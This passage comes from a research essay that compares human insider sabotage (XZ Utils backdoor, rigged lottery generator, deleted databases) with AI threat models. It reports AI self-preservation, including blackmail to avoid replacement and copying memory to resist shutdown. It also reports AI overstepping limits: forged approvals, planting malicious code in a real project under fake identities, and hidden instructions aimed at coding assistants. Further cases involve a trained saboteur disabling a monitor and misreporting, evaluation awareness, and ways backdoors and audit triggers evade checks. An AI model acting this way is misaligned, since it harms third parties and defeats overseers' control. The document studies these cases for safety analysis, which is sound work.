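This gap could matter in a catastrophe, because a developer needs to be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. A model that can edit code could use Lu's method, and staff might hesitate to withdraw it if they feared important systems would fail. It is less clear that Anthropic's existing safeguards would miss such code, since anyone who reviewed Lu's kill switch should have asked why closing one person's account would lock out the whole company. His case is therefore better evidence of a gap in the list than in the safeguards.

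Companies sometimes find out after someone leaves that an important program was running under that person's account and has stopped working. This is usually carelessness, but a model could create the same dependence deliberately. That would be harder to catch than a more obvious planted fault, because a reviewer who noticed it might reasonably take it for poor design.

The cases support the hypothesis that AI threat lists neglect maintenance roles, and Tinley's is the stronger evidence because repair work was central to his sabotage. Anthropic covers part of what he did, since its description of sandbagging includes giving a wrong answer about the cause of a bug. But it organises its pathways mainly by what the model damages, and does not single out cases where the insider who caused a fault is also asked to explain it. This could easily happen when the same model writes and repairs a company's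 code. Having a person or another developer's model do an occasional repair would be an inexpensive check. Tinley and Lu already had trusted roles when they began their sabotage, whereas the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor gained one by deception.

### How AI models react to replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would misbehave to avoid being replaced. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the experiments, which put 16 models from several developers into simulated scenarios. In the best-known one, the model read a fictional company's emails and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left it only two real options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer.

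Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Most were willing to let the executive die when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived".

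The researchers acknowledged they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers other options. A model that could argue its case to a manager might do that instead. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often models would blackmail people in practice, but they do suggest that, with few alternatives, many models of that generation would try to make sure that removing them had bad consequences. Blackmail is closer to Childs's conduct than to Lu's, because the person making the decision learns of the consequences in time to change it. The experiment provided no evidence that a model would secretly plant a kill switch.

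Those models are now old. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. This is a large improvement, but how much it means depends partly on how Anthropic achieved it.

Anthropic trained two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that such training could greatly reduce misbehaviour in the test scenarios without reducing it in a broader assessment. Sonnet 4.5's test result was a poor guide to its general behaviour, because it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but, in situations unlike its training, still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models.

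Kutasov and colleagues had more success with a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on the users' own ethical dilemmas. These conversations did not resemble the test, but they worked about as well on it and also led to better behaviour in the broader assessment. Anthropic did not train the later models on test-like scenarios, so their clean record is more convincing. However, the experiment was widely publicised, and newer models' training data may include accounts of it.

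Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation. That is still far below the 96% for Opus 4, but it means at least some of the improvement depended on the model's awareness of the test.

The original blackmail may also have had a quite different cause from Lu's grudge. Kutasov and colleagues think the models' safety training had not prepared them to use tools on their own, so they fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. On this view, Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI character might. In a related test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude. It is therefore risky to infer a model's motive from a human case, but a real engineer would suffer the same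 harm even if the model were only playing a part.

Two more recent examples involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Lynch and colleagues tested in simulated jobs. In one, the model was instructed to comply gracefully with any shutdown. When ordered to shut down, it first copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make copies. When told to remove the backup, it deleted the visible request and secretly made another copy. Self-exfiltration is the closest of Anthropic's pathways, although the model copied its memory files and not its weights.

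The other example is closer to Lu's case. While working in cybersecurity, Gemini learned that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. It then introduced security procedures without authorisation and forged a colleague's name as the approver. When it learned that it could lose its permission to edit systems for making unauthorised changes, it deleted files. Lu had also faced a loss of access, but his happened before the sabotage, whereas Gemini only risked losing access. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and describe these as individual runs, so neither example shows how common such behaviour is.

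They did not report any model that, like Tinley, planted a fault in order to be called back to fix it. This is only weak evidence that models would not do so, because none of the scenarios they describe rewarded a model for being called back. Training could accidentally create such a reward. If a model received credit for every bug it fixed, and nobody checked where the bugs came from, it would get more credit by introducing bugs itself.

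## The XZ Utils backdoor and a 2026 AI parallel

XZ Utils is free data-compression software included in many Linux systems. In February 2024, a maintainer known as "Jia Tan" released a version with a backdoor. A maintainer decides which changes go into a piece of software and publishes new versions, and Jia Tan seems to have sought the position in order to abuse it. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group.

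### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008, and he maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code changes. Jia Tan's first contribution, on 29 October 2021, was a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and Cox thinks they seem fine even in retrospect.

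In April 2022, an account named "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still pending. Collin had already accepted four others. In May, "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow, said he had too little time and energy for the project, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer.

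Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could care about the project, and reminded the list that nobody paid him for it. Ens expressed sympathy, then asked why he didn't hand the project over. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of these email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox concludes that the accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is consistent with Jia Tan later gaining that control. The pressure was hard to recognise as manipulation because Collin was overstretched and genuine users could have made the same complaints.

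Jia Tan gained control of the project in steps that a new maintainer might take for good reasons. By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan published a release for the first time and arranged to receive the reports from a Google service that automatically searches open-source software for bugs. In January 2024, Jia Tan took control of the project's web page.

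### The backdoor and its discovery

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the malicious code, hidden among the sample files used to test XZ. These files are not readable text, so reviewers were unlikely to examine them closely. The next day's release also contained an altered script that built the backdoor into the finished software. Anyone who read only the project's public source code would not have seen that script.

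The attacker's real target was SSH, the standard program for logging in to a Linux computer over a network. On Debian, Fedora and some other popular versions of Linux, SSH loaded part of XZ through another component. The backdoor let anyone with the secret key run commands on an affected computer without logging in.

Within days, the backdoor caused memory errors for people testing XZ Utils on Red Hat's versions of Linux. Jia Tan published a false explanation and a false fix, then replaced the backdoor files on 9 March and claimed that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Like Tinley at Siemens, Jia Tan had caused the fault and was also responsible for fixing it.

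The attacker may have made the errors in haste. Developers of the component that connected SSH to XZ were planning to remove the connection, which would have defeated the attack. Cox relays one security researcher's guess that this plan led the attacker to act sooner.

Fake supporters seem to have reappeared at this stage. In 2023, an account named "Hans Jansen" had contributed what looked like an ordinary speed improvement, but the backdoor later relied on it. On 25 March 2024, the same account asked Debian to adopt the newest version of XZ, and other accounts with no history elsewhere supported the request. Debian adopted that version two days later.

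Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. His message to a public security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes how he noticed that SSH logins on a development version of Debian were using a lot of processing power. He also saw memory errors, and at first he suspected Debian's own copy of XZ. He privately warned Debian and other Linux distributors on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version the same day. He published his warning on 29 March, five weeks after the first compromised release.

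The backdoor had already reached test versions of Debian and Fedora when it was discovered. Schneier writes in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that the discovery was largely accidental and came weeks before the backdoor would have spread more widely in Debian and Red Hat Linux. Nobody has seen the attacker use it, so its purpose remains unknown. According to The Intercept (2024), a large-scale security catastrophe would probably have followed if the backdoor had gone undetected, since an attacker could potentially have taken control of any vulnerable machine.

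### Whether Jia Tan was an insider

If someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, this would be a case of outside hacking. Freund thought this less likely than the maintainer's direct involvement, because the maintainer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over several weeks (quoted in Delalande, 2024).

An infiltrator like Jia Tan, who was never loyal to the project, can still be an insider, because being an insider depends on having legitimate access. Collin had the authority to grant that access and chose to do so, although the fake accounts had probably deceived him. Jia Tan was therefore an outsider during the pressure campaign but had become an insider by the end of 2022.

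Jia Tan may also have begun as an honest contributor and turned later, since the early patches seem harmless. The 2022 complaints count against this, but only if they came from fake accounts run on Jia Tan's behalf. Deliberate infiltration was rare in the British insider study, but patient infiltrators may be harder to catch.

Collin had good evidence that Jia Tan was a competent programmer, but useful work is weak evidence of good intentions when someone might do it to gain access. AI developers have a similar problem if they give a model wider permissions because it has performed well with narrower ones. A model with hidden goals would have a reason to do well until it received the access it wanted.

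### An AI agent tries to insert malicious code

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also used fake identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. It was taking part in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had asked it to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6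 Sol.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the most serious run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried permitted alternatives without success. It then found that a computer in the test network was contacting GitHub, a code-sharing website, and decided to put malicious software that the computer might download into a GitHub project.

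The project belonged to real developers who had nothing to do with the test. Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5* reports that the project's name happened to share a keyword with the test's fictional scenario. The model hid the malicious code in a change that also fixed a real bug, and spent 34 hours trying to get the change accepted.

An outside developer ran the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It then used a second account, posing as another person, to vouch for the change. It also emailed the developers under a false identity and planted hidden instructions aimed at AI coding assistants. A maintainer refused the change, and the model was still pressing the developers when it used up its token budget and the run ended.

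UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some other runs, however, the model overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access. In October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its tests.

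Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had not seen a model try to manipulate real people this way in any earlier incident or internal test.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the attack was closer to a mistake than to deliberate harm. Anthropic and UK AISI investigated by restarting the model from points in the original run, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presents this kind of investigation as a supplement to better security, since a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves.

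According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when an edit made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up.

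*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments. In a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. To the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, the researchers added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real.

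With about four of these statements, the model usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would be harmful and outside the scope of its task. Yet with all 16, it continued in all 25 replays, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Anthropic's "momentum" may explain why information that might have prevented the attack early on had so little effect later, although the two teams edited different material and their results are not directly comparable.

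When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted by the institute, though many human programmers keep such a file. The team identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

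The researchers interpret this as "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. They cannot confirm this without details of its training, and a model's written reasons may not be the ones that drive its behaviour. But a simple mistake about who was real does not explain why the model kept attacking even though it could say, when asked, that the attack would hurt someone.

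### Other models, including newer ones

The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
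| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if an attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Opus 4.8's result may be too low, because in about three-quarters of its runs it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and did so before the test was due to end.

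UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In 89% of runs, however, Astra correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might behave differently when results are real. The attacks still exceeded the limits of its task.

Newer Claude models also did much better when Anthropic replayed the original incident. They began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, even though they were continuing from Mythos 5's record of work. Some of the improvement may come from the models recognising that they were being tested. In the institute's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so far more often.

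This trend has continued. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for how often awareness of being tested influenced a model's choices in a different set of behavioural tests: 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the more recent Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

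### Comparing and coding the cases

| What to record | XZ Utils | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider altered | A shared compression library | A proposed change to a stranger's software, which the maintainer refused |
| The trusted role | Maintainer | None in the project it attacked |
| Route to trust | Over a year of useful work, with apparent fake supporters | A working bug fix and fake identities |
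| How long it lasted | Nearly 28 months from first patch to backdoor | About 34 hours |
| How many real actors took part | Unknown | One AI agent |
| Purpose | Secret access to other people's computers | Completing an assigned test |
| The trigger | Unknown | Permitted methods had failed |
| How it came to light | An engineer investigated slow logins | An outside developer tested the code; UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers |
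| Closest pathway | Code backdoors for later models | Code backdoors for later models |
| Verdict | Loose fit | Loose fit |

Jia Tan planted the kind of hidden weakness that Anthropic's backdoor pathway describes, but in shared software and for an unknown human beneficiary. The fit is loose because a coder has to change the setting and the beneficiary, but nothing else, to match the case to the pathway.

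The verdict on Mythos 5 is less certain. Its code was meant to give it control of a computer in the test network, as a backdoor would, but that control was for the model's own use, within hours. The model was an insider only at UK AISI, which had given it a computer and internet access. It was an outsider to the project's developers, so someone classifying cases strictly could exclude it.

The cases differ most in whether the actor built trust first. Jia Tan earned enough trust to add the backdoor without anyone else's approval. Mythos 5 sought approval for a single change from people who had no reason to trust it, and they caught it. Its failure is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a model patiently built a good reputation first. A model could do so more easily than a person, since it could contribute to many projects at once and would not need to earn a living.

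No pathway describes an insider who earns a role in order to abuse it. The period before the sabotage matters for safeguards because monitoring would find only useful work, even if, as Anthropic might reply, how a model got its access makes little difference once it plants a backdoor. The XZ case supports the hypothesis that the AI lists cover maintenance roles poorly, since Jia Tan's whole role was to maintain the software. The support is limited because the existing category still describes the final act.

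Fake supporters are a separate problem from collusion. A rule that two people must approve a change assumes that the two accounts belong to different people, but one attacker can control several accounts. Both attackers used false accounts to make a real maintainer feel that other people wanted the change, which an approval rule does not prevent. Neither needed those accounts to approve anything.

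The UK AISI test also involved some real cooperation between agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Anthropic argued in February that copies of an older Claude model had little opportunity to coordinate, but its argument did not cover copies leaving each other messages on public websites.

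In both cases, the immediate targets were volunteers who maintain free software, a group the eight pathways barely address. An AI developer that runs Linux servers could still install a compromised library in a routine update, and a model could then get into the developer's systems without having touched the developer's own code.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5, the version of the model it sells, would have flagged the attack on the GitHub project immediately. This is reassuring about ordinary customers, but those safeguards were off in the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in an earlier incident Anthropic investigated, a different monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. The remaining protection was the project's maintainers, who were alert enough to refuse a stranger's code. Maintainers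 have much less reason to check the work of a colleague who has helped them for two years.

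## The rigged Hot Lotto number generator

Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the right to publish XZ Utils, while Eddie Tipton got a similar level of trust with his job. From 2003 to 2015, he worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa-based organisation that supplied American lotteries with computers for drawing winning numbers. According to Fortune (2015), 37 states and territories used these computers in 2015. Tipton wrote software for them and hid code in it that made the numbers predictable on a few evenings a year.

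He was the association's director of information security for only his last two years there, according to CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots*, so he wrote the code before he had that title. But state lotteries already relied on him to update and service their machines.

### How the code worked

A computer usually produces random-looking numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value, called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the formula can calculate the result, so a fair lottery needs a seed that nobody can predict.

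The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) gives the most detailed account of Tipton's version of the generator, based on an examination of three machines that the Wisconsin Lottery had retired in 2013 and kept in locked storage. One file on them switched to predictable seeds after 8 p.m. on day 147, 327 or 363 of the year if that day was a Wednesday or Saturday. Those days fall on 27 May, 23 November and 29 December, or one day earlier in leap years.

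Wisconsin drew the numbers for its Megabucks game every Wednesday and Saturday, for a total of 314 draws from 29 December 2007 to 29 December 2010. Four of them met all three conditions. In those draws, the file calculated two seeds from details such as the machine's name, the range of numbers in the game and how many numbers were drawn. When an examiner recreated the four draws on the original machines, the machines produced the same winning numbers.

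Megabucks players choose six numbers from 49, so the number of possible combinations is:

49! ÷ (6! × 43!) = 13,983,816

A ticket with six sets of numbers normally had about one chance in 2.3 million of winning the jackpot. Tipton could narrow the possibilities to a list that fit on several index cards. In December 2007, he gave the cards to Robert Rhodes, a friend and former business partner, and told him that one of the sets would win on 29 December. Tipton may have needed more than one set because the machine's name affected the seed, and he could not be sure which machine the lottery's staff would use.

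Rhodes drove around south-west Wisconsin buying tickets, and one of them won the $2 million jackpot. He took the smaller cash option, which came to $783,257.72 after tax, and split the money with Tipton.

### Why certification missed the code

Regulators often test a number generator by looking for patterns in its output. For example, Ontario's standard, AGCO's *21. Random Number Generator (RNG)*, requires every value to have an equal chance and the results to pass several statistical tests. Tipton's code could pass such tests because its numbers looked random to anyone who did not know the seed, and only about 1% of Megabucks draws used it. A test during office hours could not have triggered it. A tester could have exposed it by setting the clock to one of the chosen evenings and running the same draw twice, which should have given identical results, but had no obvious reason to try this.

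An expert reading the file could have found the three dates, but the outside laboratory probably never saw that file. The Wisconsin examination found that the file on the machines was not the one the association had submitted for verification. Investigators in Iowa also concluded that the code went onto the machine after a lottery security firm had approved it, according to NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal*.

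This is a general limit of certification. When the testing laboratory GLI approved a different company's generator, its *Certificate of Integrity* said the findings "do not extend beyond the software and hardware components examined".

Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had described the swap to him. Tipton said he had turned the code into a working program on camera, while an outside auditor watched online, and had managed to insert his own file with the same size and checksum as the approved one. (A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, which usually changes if the file does.) This account is second-hand, from an accomplice who was cooperating with prosecutors, but it is technically plausible. Simple checksums are meant to catch accidental damage, and a programmer can adjust a file to match one, though more secure versions make this practically impossible.

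Rhodes also said the altered file would spread whenever someone copied the software to another machine, which would help explain how one programmer affected draws in several states. A Wisconsin official recalled Tipton had worked on an update to the state's machines in late 2007, shortly before Rhodes won there.

The XZ Utils attacker exploited a similar difference between the code people could review and the code computers ran. A lottery could have guarded against such a difference by having someone other than Tipton install the software and compare it byte for byte with the laboratory's approved copy.

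### The unclaimed $16.5 million ticket

Tipton bought the most valuable ticket himself. On 23 December 2010, a camera in a Des Moines convenience store recorded him buying a ticket for Hot Lotto, a game played in 15 states. The ticket won $16.5 million six days later, but lottery employees could not legally play. Early in 2011, he gave the ticket to Rhodes, who agreed to split the prize and tried to collect it through other people.

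Nobody credibly claimed the prize until the eleventh month of the one-year claim period, according to A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022), an interview with prosecutor Rob Sand. A Canadian lawyer then gave the correct serial number but could not describe what the buyer in the video was wearing. On the last day, a New York lawyer claimed the prize for a trust in Belize. Iowa required the names of the buyer and everyone who had since held the ticket, and the trust withdrew its claim rather than provide them.

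The investigation then made little progress until October 2014, when Iowa released the video and people who knew Tipton recognised his voice. The first jury convicted him in 2015, although there was no direct evidence of the code because most of the machines from that period had been wiped. According to Midpage (2017), the evidence included his expertise, his access to the machines in November 2010 and gaps in the security camera footage. Prosecutors suggested that he had used a self-deleting program. However, the altered file was still on the Wisconsin machines years after the draws, which suggests that the code was missing elsewhere simply because the machines had been wiped.

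After Tipton became a suspect, investigators connected him to other jackpots. ABA Journal reports that six large wins linked to him all came from draws on 23 November or 29 December.

| Lottery | Draw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2005 | Tipton's brother Tommy won a $568,990 jackpot |
| Wisconsin | December 2007 | Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot |
| Wisconsin | December 2010 | Rhodes had second thoughts and did not play the winning set |
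| Hot Lotto | December 2010 | Iowa refused to pay the $16.5 million prize |
| Kansas | December 2010 | Accomplices collected a prize |
| Oklahoma | 2011 | Accomplices collected a prize |

The FBI had come close to uncovering the scheme after the Colorado win, when Tommy Tipton tried to exchange consecutively numbered banknotes with a fireworks dealer. Tipton told agents he had hidden the win from his wife and his church, and they closed the case because they found no crime.

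In June 2017, the Iowa Supreme Court threw out Tipton's 2015 conviction. Laird (2017) explains in *Supreme Court’s lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement* that the state had been too slow to follow available leads. Six days after the ruling, Tipton pleaded guilty to ongoing criminal conduct under a deal that covered all the affected states. In August, a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $2 million, according to FOX6's *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*. His brother served 75 days in jail. GGB News' *Convicted Lottery Scammer Tipton Out on Parole* reports that Tipton later left prison and that his debt had fallen to $1.65 million.

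Tipton said in court that he had thought he was using a loophole and did not believe it was illegal. He later said he had done it for the challenge, according to Newser's *Hijacked Code Let Lottery Fraudster Win $24M* (2018). Neither explains why he spent years passing numbers to other people and taking a share of their winnings.

### Coding the lottery case

| What to record | Multi-State Lottery Association |
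|---|---|
| What the insider altered | Software that drew winning numbers |
| The trusted role | Programmer who also updated and serviced the machines |
| How long it lasted | 2005 to 2011 |
| How many people took part | One insider, with at least two accomplices outside |
| The trigger | A conversation about "secret numbers", by his own account |
| How it came to light | Failed attempts to collect a prize anonymously |
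| Closest pathway | Code backdoors for later models |
| Verdict | Loose fit |

Tipton's code waited for a date, like the logic bombs at Siemens, but then did no visible damage. Wisconsin's machines also drew predictable numbers in November 2008 and May 2009, and prosecutors did not connect a winning ticket to either draw. Like a typical backdoor, the weakness was harmless until someone used it. Exploiting it also required secret knowledge, as with the XZ backdoor. The Wisconsin examiner concluded that even a person with the source code could not have predicted the numbers without knowing which facts went into the seed.

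The fit is loose because the coder has to change the setting and the beneficiary. A strict coder might also object that predicting a draw is neither access nor control. But Tipton could decide who won without choosing the winning numbers, so he controlled the part of the draw that matters.

The training-data poisoning pathway does not fit this case, even loosely. In both, a single corrupted source could affect many later systems. But Tipton altered a program, and the harm spread when other machines copied it, whereas the pathway involves altering training examples, and the harm spreads when a model learns from them.

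The case gives some support to the hypothesis about maintenance roles, because Tipton's work on updates gave him a legitimate reason to change software that a laboratory had already approved. As with XZ Utils, the existing category covers the tampering but not the role that made it possible. Anthropic rates monitoring as a moderate safeguard against code backdoors, but that rating depends on reviewers seeing the code that actually runs. An AI system that writes and installs software could have the same opportunity Tipton had.

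Tipton's scheme was exposed because collecting the prize money required identifying the ticket's buyer. No inspection of a machine had uncovered it. A misaligned model that weakened a safety test would have no prize to claim, so its developer could not count on a similar mistake.

### Anthropic's audit of deliberately trained saboteurs

Anthropic audits new Claude models for misaligned behaviour before release, and cited the audits in its pilot sabotage report as evidence that the models were unlikely to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit would identify models trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work while behaving normally elsewhere.

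The researchers prepared five models, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. Two were harmless (that version itself and one trained further on documents about Claude's constitution), and the other three were saboteurs.

To create the saboteurs' training examples, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and let it plan privately before responding. They then removed the instruction and the planning, and trained the saboteurs on the remaining conversations. Two saboteurs were trained on attempts at subtle sabotage, and the third on attempts to do as much damage as possible. One of the first two was also trained on invented documents about Claude turning against Anthropic because of the company's unethical behaviour.

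The researchers call all three "overt" because none was trained to hide from auditors. In one test, a saboteur had to fix a crashing program that monitored AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It disabled the program's ability to detect anything, then reported that it had solved the problem.

An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, using the settings of a real audit. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify each of the five models as a saboteur or harmless, and he got all five right. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five correctly, though five models are a small sample.

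The automated agent found only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it left them out of its overall report, and their scores barely affected averages taken over thousands of conversations. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the test has several limits. All three saboteurs sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, so the audit might not catch a model that only did slightly worse work than it was capable of. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Some of the evidence came from reading the models' private reasoning or writing the first words of their answers for them, and these methods might not work on a more realistic saboteur.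 A model that recognised the audit could also behave well until it was over.

The audit was harder than usual because the harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic had released, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

Anthropic's auditors could also reproduce the condition that set off the sabotage fairly easily, because they know what work at Anthropic looks like and can invent more of it. A lottery inspector had no reason to try day 327. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular detail that appears by chance in one of every 10,000 test conversations. The chance that an audit of 2,100 conversations would include that detail at least once is 1 − 0.9999²¹⁰⁰, or about 19%. If the condition were a date after the model's release, and no test mentioned such a date, the chance would be zero.

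Wisconsin's examiners could work out Tipton's dates from the file rather than guess them. The numbers that make up an AI model are much harder to interpret than ordinary code, so auditors depend more on happening to test the right conditions.

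## Two insiders acting together: the Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twins from Alexandria, Virginia, both worked at Opexus, the company they attacked, whereas Eddie Tipton's accomplices all worked outside the lottery. Opexus sold software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them on its own servers. On 18 February 2025, it fired both brothers in an online meeting. According to prosecutors, Muneeb then deleted about 96 government databases in less than an hour.

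### How two convicted hackers got the jobs

In June 2015, the brothers pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to break into protected and government computers. Muneeb also admitted obstructing justice and making a false statement. A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026). CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach* reports that the brothers committed those offences while working as contractors for federal agencies.

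Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. Its background checks went back seven years, so they missed the twins' June 2015 convictions by about 16 months for Muneeb and 21 months for Sohaib. The company has since extended the checks to ten years. A ten-year check would have found both convictions when the twins were hired, but it would no longer find them today. An internet search for either name would have found news coverage of the earlier case.

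The brothers began misusing their access before they lost their jobs. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Opexus maintained the EEOC's complaints website. Sohaib looked up the password in its database and gave it to his brother, and someone then used it to get into that person's email.

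### The hour after the dismissal

Opexus dismissed both men after it discovered Sohaib's criminal record. Prosecutors give a detailed timeline of that afternoon in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026):

- 4:50 p.m.: Opexus fired the brothers. It disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection.
- 4:55: Sohaib tried to log in and failed. Muneeb got in and told his brother that he was still connected.
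- 4:56: Muneeb opened an agency's database, blocked other people from connecting to it or changing it, and gave the command to delete it.
- 4:58: He deleted a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).
- 4:59: He asked an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases.
- 5:14: Sohaib predicted a raid. Muneeb said he would clean up, and Sohaib said they would have to clean up at their other house too.
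- 5:44: Muneeb asked the AI tool how to clear all the event and application logs on a Windows server.
- 5:52: The deletions ended.
- 6:22: Muneeb began copying about 1,805 EEOC files to a USB drive.

Three days later, someone wiped both brothers' work laptops by reinstalling the operating systems. Prosecutors attribute this only to "a co-conspirator".

The Justice Department later gave a longer time for the deletions, several hours, when it announced Sohaib's conviction. Opexus told CyberScoop that it had not handled the dismissals "in an appropriate manner" and had failed to cut off the brothers' access immediately.

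Prosecutors allege that the brothers used the AI tool when they did not know the right database commands. But both questions that prosecutors quote are about clearing logs, and Muneeb asked the first after he had started deleting databases. The tool may have helped him hide evidence, but nothing in the timeline suggests that he needed it to delete the databases.

### What the courts have established

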